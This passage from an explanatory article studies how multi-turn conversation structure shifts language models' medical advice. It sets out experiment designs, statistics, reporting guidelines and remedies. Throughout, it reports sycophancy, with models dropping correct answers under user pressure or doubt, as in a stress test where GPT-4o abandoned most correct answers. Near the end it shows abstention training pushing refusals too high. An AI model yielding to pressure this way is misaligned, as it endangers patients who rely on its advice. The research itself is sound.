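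He and colleagues describe the changes with a Markov chain, a model of a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the two states are a right answer and a wrong answer. Let a be the current accuracy, p the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and q the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Then

next accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q

If the user keeps asking, accuracy approaches

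long-run accuracy = q / (p + q)

Suppose a model starts with 80% of its answers right, and at each turn it changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones (p) and corrects 10% of its wrong ones (q). At the second turn, it keeps 76 of the original 80 percentage points and gains two from the other 20, so its accuracy is 78%. Accuracy falls to 76.3% at the third turn and 69.8% at the tenth, and in the long run approaches 66.7%.

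In this example, accuracy falls even though wrong answers are twice as likely to change as right ones, because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If it started at 50% accuracy, the same rates would raise its accuracy to 52.5% at the next turn. He and colleagues saw a similar rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two percentage points. A fall in accuracy after repeated questions therefore doesn't prove that a model is more likely to change correct answers than incorrect ones.

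When the user wrote "Think again" on the maths questions, the chain predicted accuracy at the tenth turn to within 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The second error is large for a decline of about ten points. The long-run figure needs even more caution. When the user asked Gemini "Are you sure?", accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but the chain's long-run prediction is 25.8%, a level that patients are unlikely to reach because they would have to repeat the question too many times.

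The chain also assumes that only the latest answer matters. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested a similar assumption by measuring how well a model's past behaviour predicts whether it will repeat that behaviour. The last turn was the strongest predictor, but the turns two and three steps back also had some predictive value. As with the Error Propagation Rate, a mixture of easy and hard questions could produce part of this pattern even if the earlier turns had no influence.

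For a treatment choice, the chain's states could be the treatment options. A researcher would estimate how often a model moves from restarting now to waiting, from waiting to closing the appendage, and so on. These rates would describe the changes but couldn't be used to distinguish between the four explanations, because all four can produce the same rates.

### What happens inside the model

He and colleagues also looked inside Gemma 3 4B for signs that it would change its answer at the next turn. A language model processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers trained a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the change would occur.

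When the user wrote "Think again", the probe's output rose from 0.50 before the first layers to 0.89 by layer 3 and stayed there. When the user wrote "You are wrong", it never went above 0.58. The paper describes these values as predicted probabilities of a change, so they don't directly measure the probe's accuracy. A strong signal so early in the model might also reflect something simple, such as how many turns have passed. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

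Replacing part of the model's internal activity gives better evidence of a cause. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a set of science questions, about a third of them on medical subjects. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each model was given each question once alone and once with a false opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)." The researchers then replaced one head's output in the second run with its output from the first. If the correct answer became more likely again, that head had helped cause the error.

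In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to affect the last token at around layer 12, but the model selected an answer only from layer 17 onwards. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the model's agreement with the user and barely changed its accuracy on questions without an opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user stated the opinion in a second turn, after the model had answered correctly.

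When the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without naming an alternative, only four of the ten most important heads were the same. Several of the new heads carried the original correct answer, and the researchers conclude that these heads suppress it. This supports treating agreement with a stated view and reactions to doubt as separate explanations. However, the user also said they thought the answer was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what "Are you sure?" would do on its own.

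Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that language models use some of the same parameters to agree with users and to learn from the conversation. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they selected the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that contributed most to following a user's unsupported claims and doubts. Setting these to zero made the models less likely to give in to the user, but also less likely to accept a correction from a credible source. A separate search for the parameters behind responses to credible sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their parameters.

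These models are small, and nobody has shown that the same components exist in the leading chatbots. It is also unclear how the components arise. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) notes that researchers still don't understand well how the internal changes from post-training lead to sycophancy.

### Facts scattered through a long history

There is only weak evidence that strong models lose much accuracy when facts are scattered across turns, at least for diagnosis and short conversations. In MINT, GPT-5-mini lost almost no accuracy when the question came last, and GPT-4 gained only about four points when Johri and colleagues condensed its interviews.

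In ThReadMed-QA, two average GPT-5 replies add about 770 words to the history by the third question, while two physicians' replies add about 125. The patient's facts are therefore much closer together in the control, which uses the physicians' replies. If distance between the facts were the main problem, GPT-5 should have done better in the control, but it did worse.

All these histories are short compared with what some users build up. A patient might mention poor kidney function on the first day of a session and ask about apixaban on the twentieth, with tens of thousands of words in between. To test whether the model still makes full use of the first mention, an experimenter could have the patient mention her kidneys again in the last message of half the sessions. If the model recommends waiting more often in those sessions, it may have been underusing the first mention, or the repetition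 may have made the fact seem more important. Having the patient repeat an irrelevant fact from the first day in other sessions would show how much repetition itself matters.

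## How to test for an effect of conversation structure

Many published experiments change several things at once when they move from one message to several turns. An experiment based on the apixaban case can test treatment choices while changing one thing at a time. A reader who can write a short program could run it through a model's API.

### Four ways to hold the conversation

Every conversation opens with the same description of the woman with the stomach ulcer and ends with the same question: "Which of the three do you recommend? Name the treatment." The rest depends on the structure:

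| Structure | What the user sends | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Together | One message with the case, a sentence listing the three options, and the final question | 1 |
| One at a time | The case with one option and "Do you recommend it?", then a second option and "Which do you recommend?", then the third option and the final question | 3 |
| One at a time with filler | The same messages, with an unrelated request after each of the first two recommendations | 5 |
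| Restated | One message in a fresh session that joins the user's sentences from the one-at-a-time version, leaving out the two earlier questions | 1 |

Each option needs wording that is clear in any position. "Restart it in four weeks" is unclear if it comes first, so the user should write "restart apixaban in four weeks" every time.

The filler should be a message unrelated to the patient, such as "How do I convert pounds to kilograms?" A thank-you might sound like approval of the last recommendation. A request to double-check is not neutral enough, because some such requests lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in MedQA-Followup.

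Three options can appear in six orders, and each option takes each position twice. With ten runs of every version, one case takes 4 × 6 × 10 = 240 conversations. The result might hold only for that case, so a full study needs more vignettes (short written cases). With 40 vignettes, it takes 9,600 conversations and 24,000 replies per model.

Some vignettes should describe close decisions, as those by Landon's team do. Others should have one option that guidelines clearly favour, so that the experiment can also detect errors.

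The experimenter should record the exact model version, keep the default temperature and run the conversations in random order. If all the one-at-a-time sessions ran after a model update and the other sessions ran before it, the effect of the update would look like an effect of structure. Every conversation should continue to the final question whatever the model says earlier, unlike in stick-or-switch.

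### What each control rules out

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Runs every version ten times in fresh sessions | Chance differences between sessions |
| All six orders | Uses each order equally often in every structure | A preference for a position that looks like a preference for a treatment |
| Rejoined text | Compares Restated with Together | Information lost or reworded when the user splits the message |
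| Filler turns | Adds unrelated requests and replies | The length of the conversation |
| Swapped labels | Changes which letter stands for which treatment, if the model answers with a letter | A preference for a letter, or software that misreads the answer |
| Substituted replies | Replaces the model's earlier replies with prepared ones | The influence of the model's own earlier advice |

Suppose a model recommends waiting in 35% of Together sessions, 36% of Restated sessions, 52% of one-at-a-time sessions and 53% of those with filler. Changing the wording from Together to Restated barely changes the result, so the wording does not explain the higher rate in one-at-a-time sessions. If the Restated rate had also been 52%, the wording would explain the whole difference. Adding filler also has almost no effect. The cause is probably the separate turns or the replies between them. The experimenter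 can test the effect of the replies by substituting others, as Munnangi and Savage did with physicians' replies.

The filler test is indirect because it measures the effect of lengthening a conversation from three turns to five, and the step from one turn to three might matter more. A more direct test would place two filler turns before a message that names all the options together, which would add 2,400 conversations.

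An experiment on treatment choices needs a separate check of whether rejoining the text changes the model's recommendations. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, average accuracy barely changed when the researchers rejoined the pieces, but accuracy can't be measured for close decisions because they have no single correct answer. The experimenter has to compare how often the model makes each recommendation instead.

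Answer labels matter mostly when someone adapts exam questions. In Guo and colleagues' published prompts, the first message lists the target before the distractor and asks for a letter. If their software kept that order, a model that favours the letter A would look accurate at the first turn. The second message introduces another option and asks the model to stick or switch, but the printed version gives the new option no letter and doesn't repeat the answer format. A reply of "B" could then mean either the old distractor or the new one. This ambiguity makes it more plausible that a formatting problem explains the Qwen 3 models' chance-level scores, though only the transcripts could confirm it.

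### A measure of disagreement

The experimenter needs to know how much more often two sessions disagree when their structures differ. Let pᵢ be the share of sessions that recommend option i under one structure, and qᵢ the share under another. Two sessions with different structures disagree with a probability of

between = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

Two sessions with the same structure disagree with a probability of 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² or 1 − Σᵢ qᵢ², depending on which structure they share. The average of the two is

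within = 1 − ½ Σᵢ pᵢ² − ½ Σᵢ qᵢ²

Subtracting the second from the first gives

between − within = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ² − Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ = ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if each structure always produces its own answer.

Suppose a model splits 80/20 between restarting and waiting when the user names the options together, and 50/50 when the user names them one at a time. Two sessions with different structures disagree with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.50. Two sessions with the same structure disagree with probability 0.32 if the options are named together and 0.50 if they are named one at a time, which averages 0.41. The excess disagreement is 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09.

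With two options, the measure equals the square of the shift in shares, so 0.09 corresponds to a shift of 30 percentage points and 0.01 to a shift of 10. Because a small value can correspond to a shift that matters to patients, studies should also report the shares.

Putting the observed shares straight into the formula overstates the effect, because chance makes them differ even when the true shares are the same. A model that splits 60/40 under both structures would get an average score of 0.048 from ten runs of each, as if its shares had shifted by 22 points. Counting pairs of separate runs removes this bias. If restarting wins 8 to 2 in one set of ten runs and ties 5 to 5 in the other, then:

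- within the first set, 16 of 45 pairs disagree (0.356)
- within the second set, 25 of 45 pairs disagree (0.556)
- between the sets, 50 of 100 pairs disagree (0.500)

The estimate is 0.500 − 0.456 = 0.044, about half the 0.09 that the observed shares would give. Estimates for single vignettes will sometimes be negative. The experimenter should keep them that way when averaging, because setting them to zero would bring back the bias.

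The comparison should also use the same order of options under both structures. For example, a model might always recommend the first option in a list but the last option in a sequence. Over all six orders, each treatment would get a third of the recommendations under both structures, so the pooled measure would be 0. But within any single order, the model would always recommend different treatments under the two structures, so the measure would be 1. The experimenter should therefore calculate the measure for each order and average the six results. The same formula measures an order effect if p and q come from two orders within one structure.

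### Why 9,600 conversations are not 9,600 observations

The 60 one-at-a-time conversations about the woman with the ulcer give a precise estimate for her case but little information about other cases. To generalise to other treatment decisions, the analysis has to treat each vignette as one observation, which gives a sample of 40.

Each vignette appears under every structure, so the experimenter can compare structures within the same vignette. The model might recommend the clinicians' preferred treatment in 90% of Together sessions for one vignette and 20% for another. Subtracting one structure's share from the other's within each vignette removes this difference between cases. The average of the 40 differences estimates the structure effect, and their spread determines the interval around it.

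An analysis that treated all the conversations as independent would give a 95% interval of at most about ±2.8 points for a comparison of two structures. Suppose, though, that the true effect varies between vignettes with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the model is evenly split, which makes chance variation as large as possible. The correct intervals are then much wider:

| Vignettes | Runs of each version | Conversations per model | 95% interval |
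|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 9,600 | ±5.6 points |
| 40 | 100 | 96,000 | ±4.9 points |
| 80 | 5 | 9,600 | ±4.4 points |
| 80 | 10 | 19,200 | ±3.9 points |

Doubling the number of vignettes helps more than increasing the number of runs tenfold. An experimenter who can write 80 good vignettes should probably do so and run each version five times. However, writing vignettes takes clinicians' time, while extra runs require only more computing.

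A bootstrap gives an interval for the disagreement measure. The computer draws 40 vignettes at random with replacement, keeps all the conversations that belong to each, and recalculates the average. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual conversations rather than whole vignettes would make the interval too narrow.

The same issue arises with the real patient threads studied by Munnangi and Savage, who also used 10,000 bootstrap samples. They pooled the fourth to sixth questions into a late group of 210 replies, but those replies come from only 109 threads, so the interval for that group should be computed by resampling whole threads. They tested the decline from the first question with a Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for independent sets of scores. Comparing each thread's first score with its own later one would account for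 the pairing within threads.

The experimenter should choose the main comparison before running anything. Four structures give six possible comparisons, and six orders give fifteen more within each structure, so some will look significant by chance. The experimenter should also choose in advance which treatment's share to track. If a model recommends two treatments equally often, whichever is ahead after ten runs will have an average share of 62%, but its share in the next ten runs will average 50%. An experimenter who tracked the most popular Together answer would therefore see an average drop of 12 points in the other structures even if structure had no effect.

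A reader with less time could run only the apixaban case, testing six orders five times each in both the Together and one-at-a-time conditions. These 60 conversations would give an interval of up to about ±25 points. The test could detect a model that reverses its advice, but it would probably miss a shift of 10 points.

### Harmful, harmless and beneficial changes

Before anyone reads the model's replies, clinicians should rate each option in each vignette as preferred, acceptable or harmful. Researchers can then classify a shift in the model's recommendation as harmful if it is towards a harmful option, beneficial if it is away from one, and medically harmless if it is between two acceptable options.

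Averaging across vignettes can hide the effects of conversation structure. Suppose the share of sessions that recommend the preferred treatment falls by 20 percentage points in ten vignettes, rises by 20 points in another ten and stays the same in the remaining twenty. The average change is zero, although the structure affected half the vignettes. The disagreement measure would be above zero, but it ignores the direction of each change, so the study should also report harmful and beneficial shifts separately.

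Chance will also produce some rises and falls. To estimate how many, the experimenter can split the runs from a single structure into two halves and compare them in the same way. The experimenter can then compare the different structures using sets of runs the same size as those halves. Only the rises and falls beyond the number found between the halves count as evidence that structure has an effect.

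Guo and colleagues' two-turn test, which used mostly diagnostic and factual exam questions, shows how much it can matter to count switches to correct and incorrect suggestions separately. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 switched to a correct suggestion in 93.1% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 91.8%, but GPT-5.2 switched to an incorrect one in only 4.2% of cases and Llama in 38.5%. A single count of changed answers would make Llama look only somewhat less stable, even though nearly all its extra changes were errors.

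### Turning free text into recommendations

The model should answer in its own words, as it would to a patient. Researchers then have to sort the 9,600 final replies into five categories: restart now, restart in four weeks, close the appendage, something else, or no recommendation. The last two must stay in the analysis. If a model more often declines to choose when the options are presented separately, excluding those replies would remove part of the effect.

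Researchers should write the rules for sorting replies before collecting them, because some replies may be hard to classify. For example, "restart in ten days" is not one of the three options, and "restart once her doctor is satisfied that the ulcer is healing" gives no date. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) notes that chatbots may call an option "reasonable" or list several without choosing, and advises researchers to plan for this in a protocol.

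The same article suggests sending a standardised follow-up prompt when a chatbot doesn't give a definite decision. In this experiment, sending it only after those replies would add a second turn to some Together conversations, so the structures would no longer differ as intended. Recording "no recommendation" is safer, as is sending the follow-up in every conversation and analysing the answers before and after it separately.

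A second language model can sort most of the replies. It should receive only the final reply, with no sign of the conversation's structure. The final question therefore asks the model being tested to name the treatment, because the second model can't classify "I'd stay with my first suggestion" without the earlier turns.

Clinicians should then code a random sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's answers. The experimenter should compare their codes with the judge's separately for each structure, because a judge with high overall agreement can still produce a false effect if it makes more errors under one structure. Suppose the model recommends restarting in 60% of sessions under both structures, but the judge misclassifies 2% of those recommendations as advice to wait in Together sessions and 12% in one-at-a-time sessions. The recorded shares would be 58.8% and 52.8%, a false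 effect of six points, even though the judge is right about 96% of replies overall.

Finding such a fault takes a fairly large sample. If the judge misreads about 5% of replies, checking 100 replies per structure measures the difference between two structures' error rates to within about ±6 points. Checking 400 per structure narrows this to ±3. At 20 seconds each, the 1,600 replies from four structures would take a clinician about nine hours. At least two clinicians should code them independently, because the judge is unlikely to agree with clinicians more than the clinicians agree with each other.

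### HealthBench and the worst of several replies

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores open-ended replies without an answer key. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote separate scoring criteria for each one. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part and that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations the physicians had described. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that the conversations range from 1 to 19 turns, average 2.6, and have more than 48,000 scoring criteria in total.

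These conversations are closer to ordinary use than exam questions, but comparing long ones with short ones doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because they also differ in patient, facts and scoring list. An experimenter could measure that effect by joining the user's messages from one conversation into a single message and applying the same scoring list to both versions. This would work best for the 3,671 conversations in the Consensus subset, where several physicians validated the 34 criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care. Criteria that refer to an earlier reply would need rewriting.

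HealthBench is also useful because it measures bad replies, which an average can hide. A worst-of-k score is the lowest score among k replies to the same conversation, averaged over all conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third, and that responses to emergencies and requests for missing context remain unreliable.

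The size of such a drop depends on k. If a model gives a harmful recommendation with probability r in each session, the chance of at least one in k sessions is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With ten sessions, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 18% for a model that gives harmful advice 2% of the time and 40% for one that does so 5% of the time. Worst-of-k scores therefore get worse as k rises, even for the same model, and comparisons between structures are fair only if k is the same. The ten runs in the apixaban experiment are enough to calculate a worst-of-10 score for every version. But a patient usually receives one reply, so the average rate of harm is a better guide to that patient's risk.

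### What the reporting guidelines require

Two reporting guidelines cover much of what a reader would need to repeat such an experiment. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers medical research with language models more broadly.

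| Detail | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | State whether the prompts went into separate sessions | No specific item |
| Prompts | Provide the prompts and describe how the team developed them | Describe how the team designed and selected the prompts, and the data behind them |
| Repeats | Describe any test of reproducibility | Report the consistency of outputs, where relevant |
| Sample size | Report how the team determined it | No item on the number of runs |
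| Model replies | Provide all of them | Specify the form of the output before and after processing |
| Date | Give the day, month and year, and the place | Give the date for closed models |
| People who score replies | State their number and background, and whether they knew which chatbot wrote each reply | Report their qualifications, their instructions and how far they agreed |

*Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* explains that the item on sessions exists because earlier messages can influence later replies. Huo and colleagues' review of 137 earlier studies found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date, the number of sessions or the number of prompts. If a study doesn't report how many sessions it used, a reader can't tell whether a chatbot answered the twentieth question with the previous nineteen in its input.

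Neither checklist sets a minimum number of runs. CHART's explanatory article gives an invented example of a study that collects replies for 60 patient cases and reports that reproducibility was not assessed. The example illustrates how to fill in the form rather than how to design a good study, but it shows that a team can report everything required after running each prompt once. TRIPOD-LLM is more specific about settings that affect how much the answers vary, such as the temperature and the random seed.

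Recent studies of conversations still omit many details of their methods. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found that none reported its prompts in full and three did not report them at all. Only one of the eight cited a guideline for research with language models.

No item in either checklist specifically covers the order of the options or the turn in which each fact appears. Researchers who test conversation structure should therefore publish complete transcripts, including the model's intermediate replies, and label each with its vignette, structure, order and run. Other researchers could then recalculate the disagreement within and between structures, or sort the replies by different rules, without paying for 9,600 new conversations.

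## How to reduce the effect

A user can rearrange the conversation, a developer can add checks around the model, and the company that trains the model can change how it responds. Any of these can make recommendations steadier. A model that never changed its recommendation would resist every baseless objection, but it would also keep recommending apixaban after the woman with the ulcer reported black, tarry stools, which can mean she is bleeding again.

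### Two things to measure

A fair test of a remedy counts both the unwarranted changes it prevents and the warranted revisions it keeps. Suppose researchers run 200 conversations before and after training a model to resist pressure. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented numbers | Recommendation changes before training | Recommendation changes after training |
|---|---|---|
| User objects but adds no facts (100 conversations) | 40 | 5 |
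| Patient reports a symptom that justifies a change (100 conversations) | 90 | 45 |

The training prevents 35 unwarranted changes but also 45 warranted revisions. Whether it helps overall depends on how common and how harmful each error is. If 900 of every 1,000 follow-ups contain nothing new, the training prevents 315 unwarranted changes and 45 warranted revisions, so it does more good than harm only if a lost revision is less than seven times as harmful as an unwarranted change. For the ulcer patient, switching between two defensible restart dates may do little harm, while taking an anticoagulant during a new bleed could kill her.

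A study that measured only the first row would give its best score to a model that never changes its answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) avoids this by measuring both sycophancy and stubbornness. It tests each question in four versions: neutral, with pressure from the user, with new information, and with both. The fourth version is realistic because a patient might write, "I'd rather wait, and my stools were black this morning."

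However, the new information in that test is deliberately false, and the test scores a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer. When a patient pastes in a false passage, the model should reject it, so a medical version of the test should use true facts about the patient instead.

### Restating the case

The simplest remedy is to repeat all the facts and options before asking for a final recommendation. Laban and colleagues tested two forms of this on code, database, maths and software-tool tasks. In one, the user's last message restated all the earlier messages. In the other, each message repeated all the earlier information and added a new piece.

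| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces rejoined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the pieces at every turn recovered 31% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 18% of GPT-4o's. (The paper's estimate of 15% to 20% matches only the GPT-4o result.) Restating everything at the end recovered 44% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Some of that gain may come from the extra turn, which gives the model another attempt.

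A patient usually knows when she is about to act on an answer, so she can restate her whole case in one message then. Laban and colleagues call this final restatement unrealistic because software has no way to identify the last message in advance, but that problem doesn't usually apply to the patient herself. Combining only some of the messages may not help much. When the researchers divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, both models became much less reliable even with two pieces.

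Some medical evidence also supports restating the options. In a control experiment for *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini reconsidered its diagnosis after receiving advice. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the advice named only a wrong diagnosis and 82.9% when it named both the wrong diagnosis and the correct one. The accuracy of Med42-8B, a small medical model, rose much more, from 9.8% to 66.1%. These figures probably overstate the benefit to a patient, because the researchers knew the correct diagnosis and made sure to include it, while a patient may not have heard of it.

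### Starting a fresh session

Even when everything was restated in the old conversation, both models scored 14 to 18 points lower than they did with the rejoined message. Starting a new conversation also removes the model's earlier replies. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and pasting the result into a new conversation.

The user should check the summary before starting the new session. If it describes the woman as "a patient who should restart early", it carries the old recommendation into the new session. If it leaves out her kidney function, the second answer may be worse than the first. The user should also turn off memory features.

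Laban and colleagues also advise users to try again if a conversation goes badly. That works well for code, because a programmer can test the result by running it. A patient can't test a recommendation that way and may stop when she gets the answer she wants. If a model recommends restarting treatment in 80% of sessions and waiting in 20%, a patient who hopes to wait has a 67% chance of seeing that advice at least once in five sessions. She should decide in advance how many sessions to run and take all the answers to her doctor.

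Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for a fresh session. Setting it to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability (the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores) from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the instruction arrived one piece at a time, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8 points, and GPT-4o-mini's didn't improve. Even at a temperature of 0, small differences early in a conversation can grow over later turns.

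### Holding the question back

A user can also give all the facts before asking for a recommendation. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, this recovered much of the accuracy that weaker models had lost. However, waiting for all the facts can delay urgent advice. Someone who reports black stools needs to learn from the first reply that this could be an emergency, so a developer who instructs a model to wait for more facts should exempt urgent warnings. Patients also don't always know which facts matter, and may not mention taking ibuprofen unless they are asked.

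Software can control some of what the model sees at each turn. The published prompt for *MedAction* (2026), a system for diagnosis over several turns, restates the case and lists every test ordered so far before giving the new results. It includes the diagnostic history from only a set number of recent turns, which limits how much of its old reasoning the model sees.

The same prompt also includes an instruction that can introduce a new problem, which is to treat an unavailable test as a reason to change diagnostic direction. A missing scanner is not evidence about the patient's disease, so the model may need to choose another test, but it has no reason to consider its leading diagnosis less likely.

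### Running several option orders

A developer can have software submit the same case in all six orders of the three treatments, each in a fresh session, and compare the recommendations. This takes six times as much computing as a single answer.

Suppose the model recommends restarting apixaban now in four of six orders and waiting four weeks in the other two. A model that recommended each option half the time, regardless of order, would produce a four-to-two split in either direction 47% of the time. A model that recommended restarting 90% of the time would recommend waiting at least twice only 11% of the time. So the recommendation probably isn't firm, but the split doesn't show that order caused the disagreement.

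The software can check in which two orders the model recommended waiting. Waiting comes first in two of the six orders. If these are the same two orders, position is a plausible cause, since two orders picked at random would be that pair only one time in 15. Repeating each order would show whether position is the cause.

The user doesn't need these calculations. A suitable message might be:

> "The system compared your three options six times, in different orders. In four comparisons it recommended restarting apixaban now, and in two it recommended waiting four weeks, although your medical details were the same. Neither answer is a firm recommendation. It would be best to ask the doctor who treated your ulcer how your risk of another bleed compares with your risk of a stroke."

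The message shouldn't describe the result as a 67% chance that restarting is right. Four out of six is how often the model recommended restarting, and a model can give the wrong answer most of the time. The software also shouldn't show only the majority answer, because that would hide from the patient that the model gave conflicting answers.

### What majority voting can and can't fix

Taking the majority of many runs removes random variation. If most runs share the same error, it makes the error more consistent. Suppose there are two treatments, one is better, and the runs are independent:

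| Share of runs that recommend the better treatment | Majority of 5 runs is right | Majority of 15 runs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |

If naming the options one at a time lowers the share of runs that give the right advice from 70% to 40%, repeating that conversation and taking a vote produces worse final advice than a single run.

Using every order of the treatments equally often helps reveal a bias toward one position in the list. Three treatments can be listed in six orders, so a model that always chooses the first will recommend each treatment twice, and the tie exposes the bias. But reordering doesn't correct for the user's stated preference, a misleading passage she pasted in, or gaps in the model's medical knowledge, because these can affect all six answers.

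When a model's answers are put to a vote, the software should count them itself rather than show them to the model and ask for a final answer. In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 82.9% when the advice named both diagnoses without a count, and 62.4% when the advice added that only one of five clinicians supported the correct diagnosis. Those votes came from clinicians, but a count of the model's own answers might sway it in the same way.

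No published medical study seems to have tested voting over option orders as a remedy.

### Comparing with a clean summary and referring to a clinician

One way to check for the effect requires only one extra session. Once the conversation reaches a recommendation, software extracts the facts and options from the user's messages, leaves out the model's replies, and submits them to a new session. If the two recommendations differ, the software issues a warning.

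Some warnings will be false alarms, because a model that splits 80/20 between two answers will give different answers in two sessions 32% of the time by chance. The answer based on the summary isn't necessarily better, since the summary might have left out the ibuprofen. If the model makes the same mistake in both sessions, the check will miss it.

Sending disagreements to a clinician deals with the question of which answer to trust, but takes time. With six runs, a developer has to decide how much disagreement justifies a referral:

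| Rule for referral | Model with a 95/5 split: cases referred | Model with an 80/20 split: cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one different answer | 26% | 26% |
| At least two different answers | 3% | 66% |

Under the stricter rule in the first row, 10,000 conversations with a 95/5 split would produce about 2,650 referrals. A clinician spending three minutes on each would need more than 130 hours.

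In Kızıltoprak and colleagues' gum disease study, a specialist who reviewed only the cases where Claude Sonnet 5's answers were split would have seen about one case in nine and could have caught half of the errors in its majority answers. The clinician should also judge the case before seeing the model's answers, because earlier research cited in *ROUNDS* found that inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy.

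### Instructions and confidence scores

A developer can tell the model in its standing instructions to put evidence above agreement. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes such instructions as a code of conduct for medical conversations. The problem can be large. In the paper's stress test, GPT-4o abandoned 96.2% of its correct answers after three turns of pressure from a simulated chief of medicine, compared with 16.2% after routine requests to check.

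Instructions take almost no effort to add but can have side effects. In MedQA-Followup, for example, the warning about blind spots made Claude Sonnet 4 lose more accuracy after neutral requests.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, tried giving the model a record of its own confidence. After each answer, their software calculates a confidence score from the probabilities of the tokens in a fixed phrase, "The correct answer: X". It adds the score to the conversation history, so at the next turn the model sees both what it answered and how confident it was. The score is

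confidence = exp((1/n) Σ log p(w))

where p(w) is the probability of each of the phrase's n tokens, given the text before it.

Confidence scores raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8% in a test that followed general multiple-choice questions with eight rounds of different challenges. Accuracy also varied less from round to round with the scores. In a separate test, instructions that described the user as friendly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to about 64%, so a description of the user can affect accuracy more than the confidence scores did.

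The formula overstates the model's confidence in its answer because it averages over the whole phrase, and the model is nearly certain of the words before X, which its instructions dictate. If the phrase has five tokens and the first four have a probability of 1, an answer that the model gives a 50% chance gets a confidence of 0.5^(1/5), or 0.87. An answer at 90% gets 0.98. The scores can also entrench a mistake that the model is confident about, and a score from before the patient mentioned black stools is out of date. The method requires token probabilities, which developers can't get from every model.

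Li, Miao and colleagues also introduce a measure called position-weighted consistency, which gives more credit for staying right early in the conversation:

f = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + … + sₙ₋₁γⁿ⁻¹

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model's answer at round i is correct and 0 if it isn't, and γ is a number between 0 and ½. Because γ is below ½, a correct answer counts for more than all later ones combined. With γ = 0.4, a model that is right, wrong, right and right scores 1 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 1.224, while a model that is right twice and then wrong twice scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

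The second model ranks higher even though its final answer is wrong. That ranking makes sense if users often leave early, but a patient who acts on the last recommendation would be better off with the first model. The measure tracks only answers that were right at the start, so a model that never changes its answers gets a perfect score. It does not measure warranted revisions.

### Training on conversations and on abstention

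Training can address a model's tendency to answer before it has enough information. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths and coding problems that arrived in pieces. In some training conversations, the model eventually received the whole problem and earned a reward for solving it. Others stopped while information was still missing, and the model earned a reward for abstaining. The conversations started short and grew longer as the model improved.

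When instructions arrived in pieces, Qwen3-8B kept 62.6% of its single-message performance before the training and 75.1% after it. The share of problems with missing information that it declined to answer rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. The tests included database and software-tool tasks that weren't part of the training, but no medical tasks.

The balance between the two rewards mattered a great deal. The researchers varied it for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

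| Share of training conversations that reward abstention | Single-message performance kept | Abstains when information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

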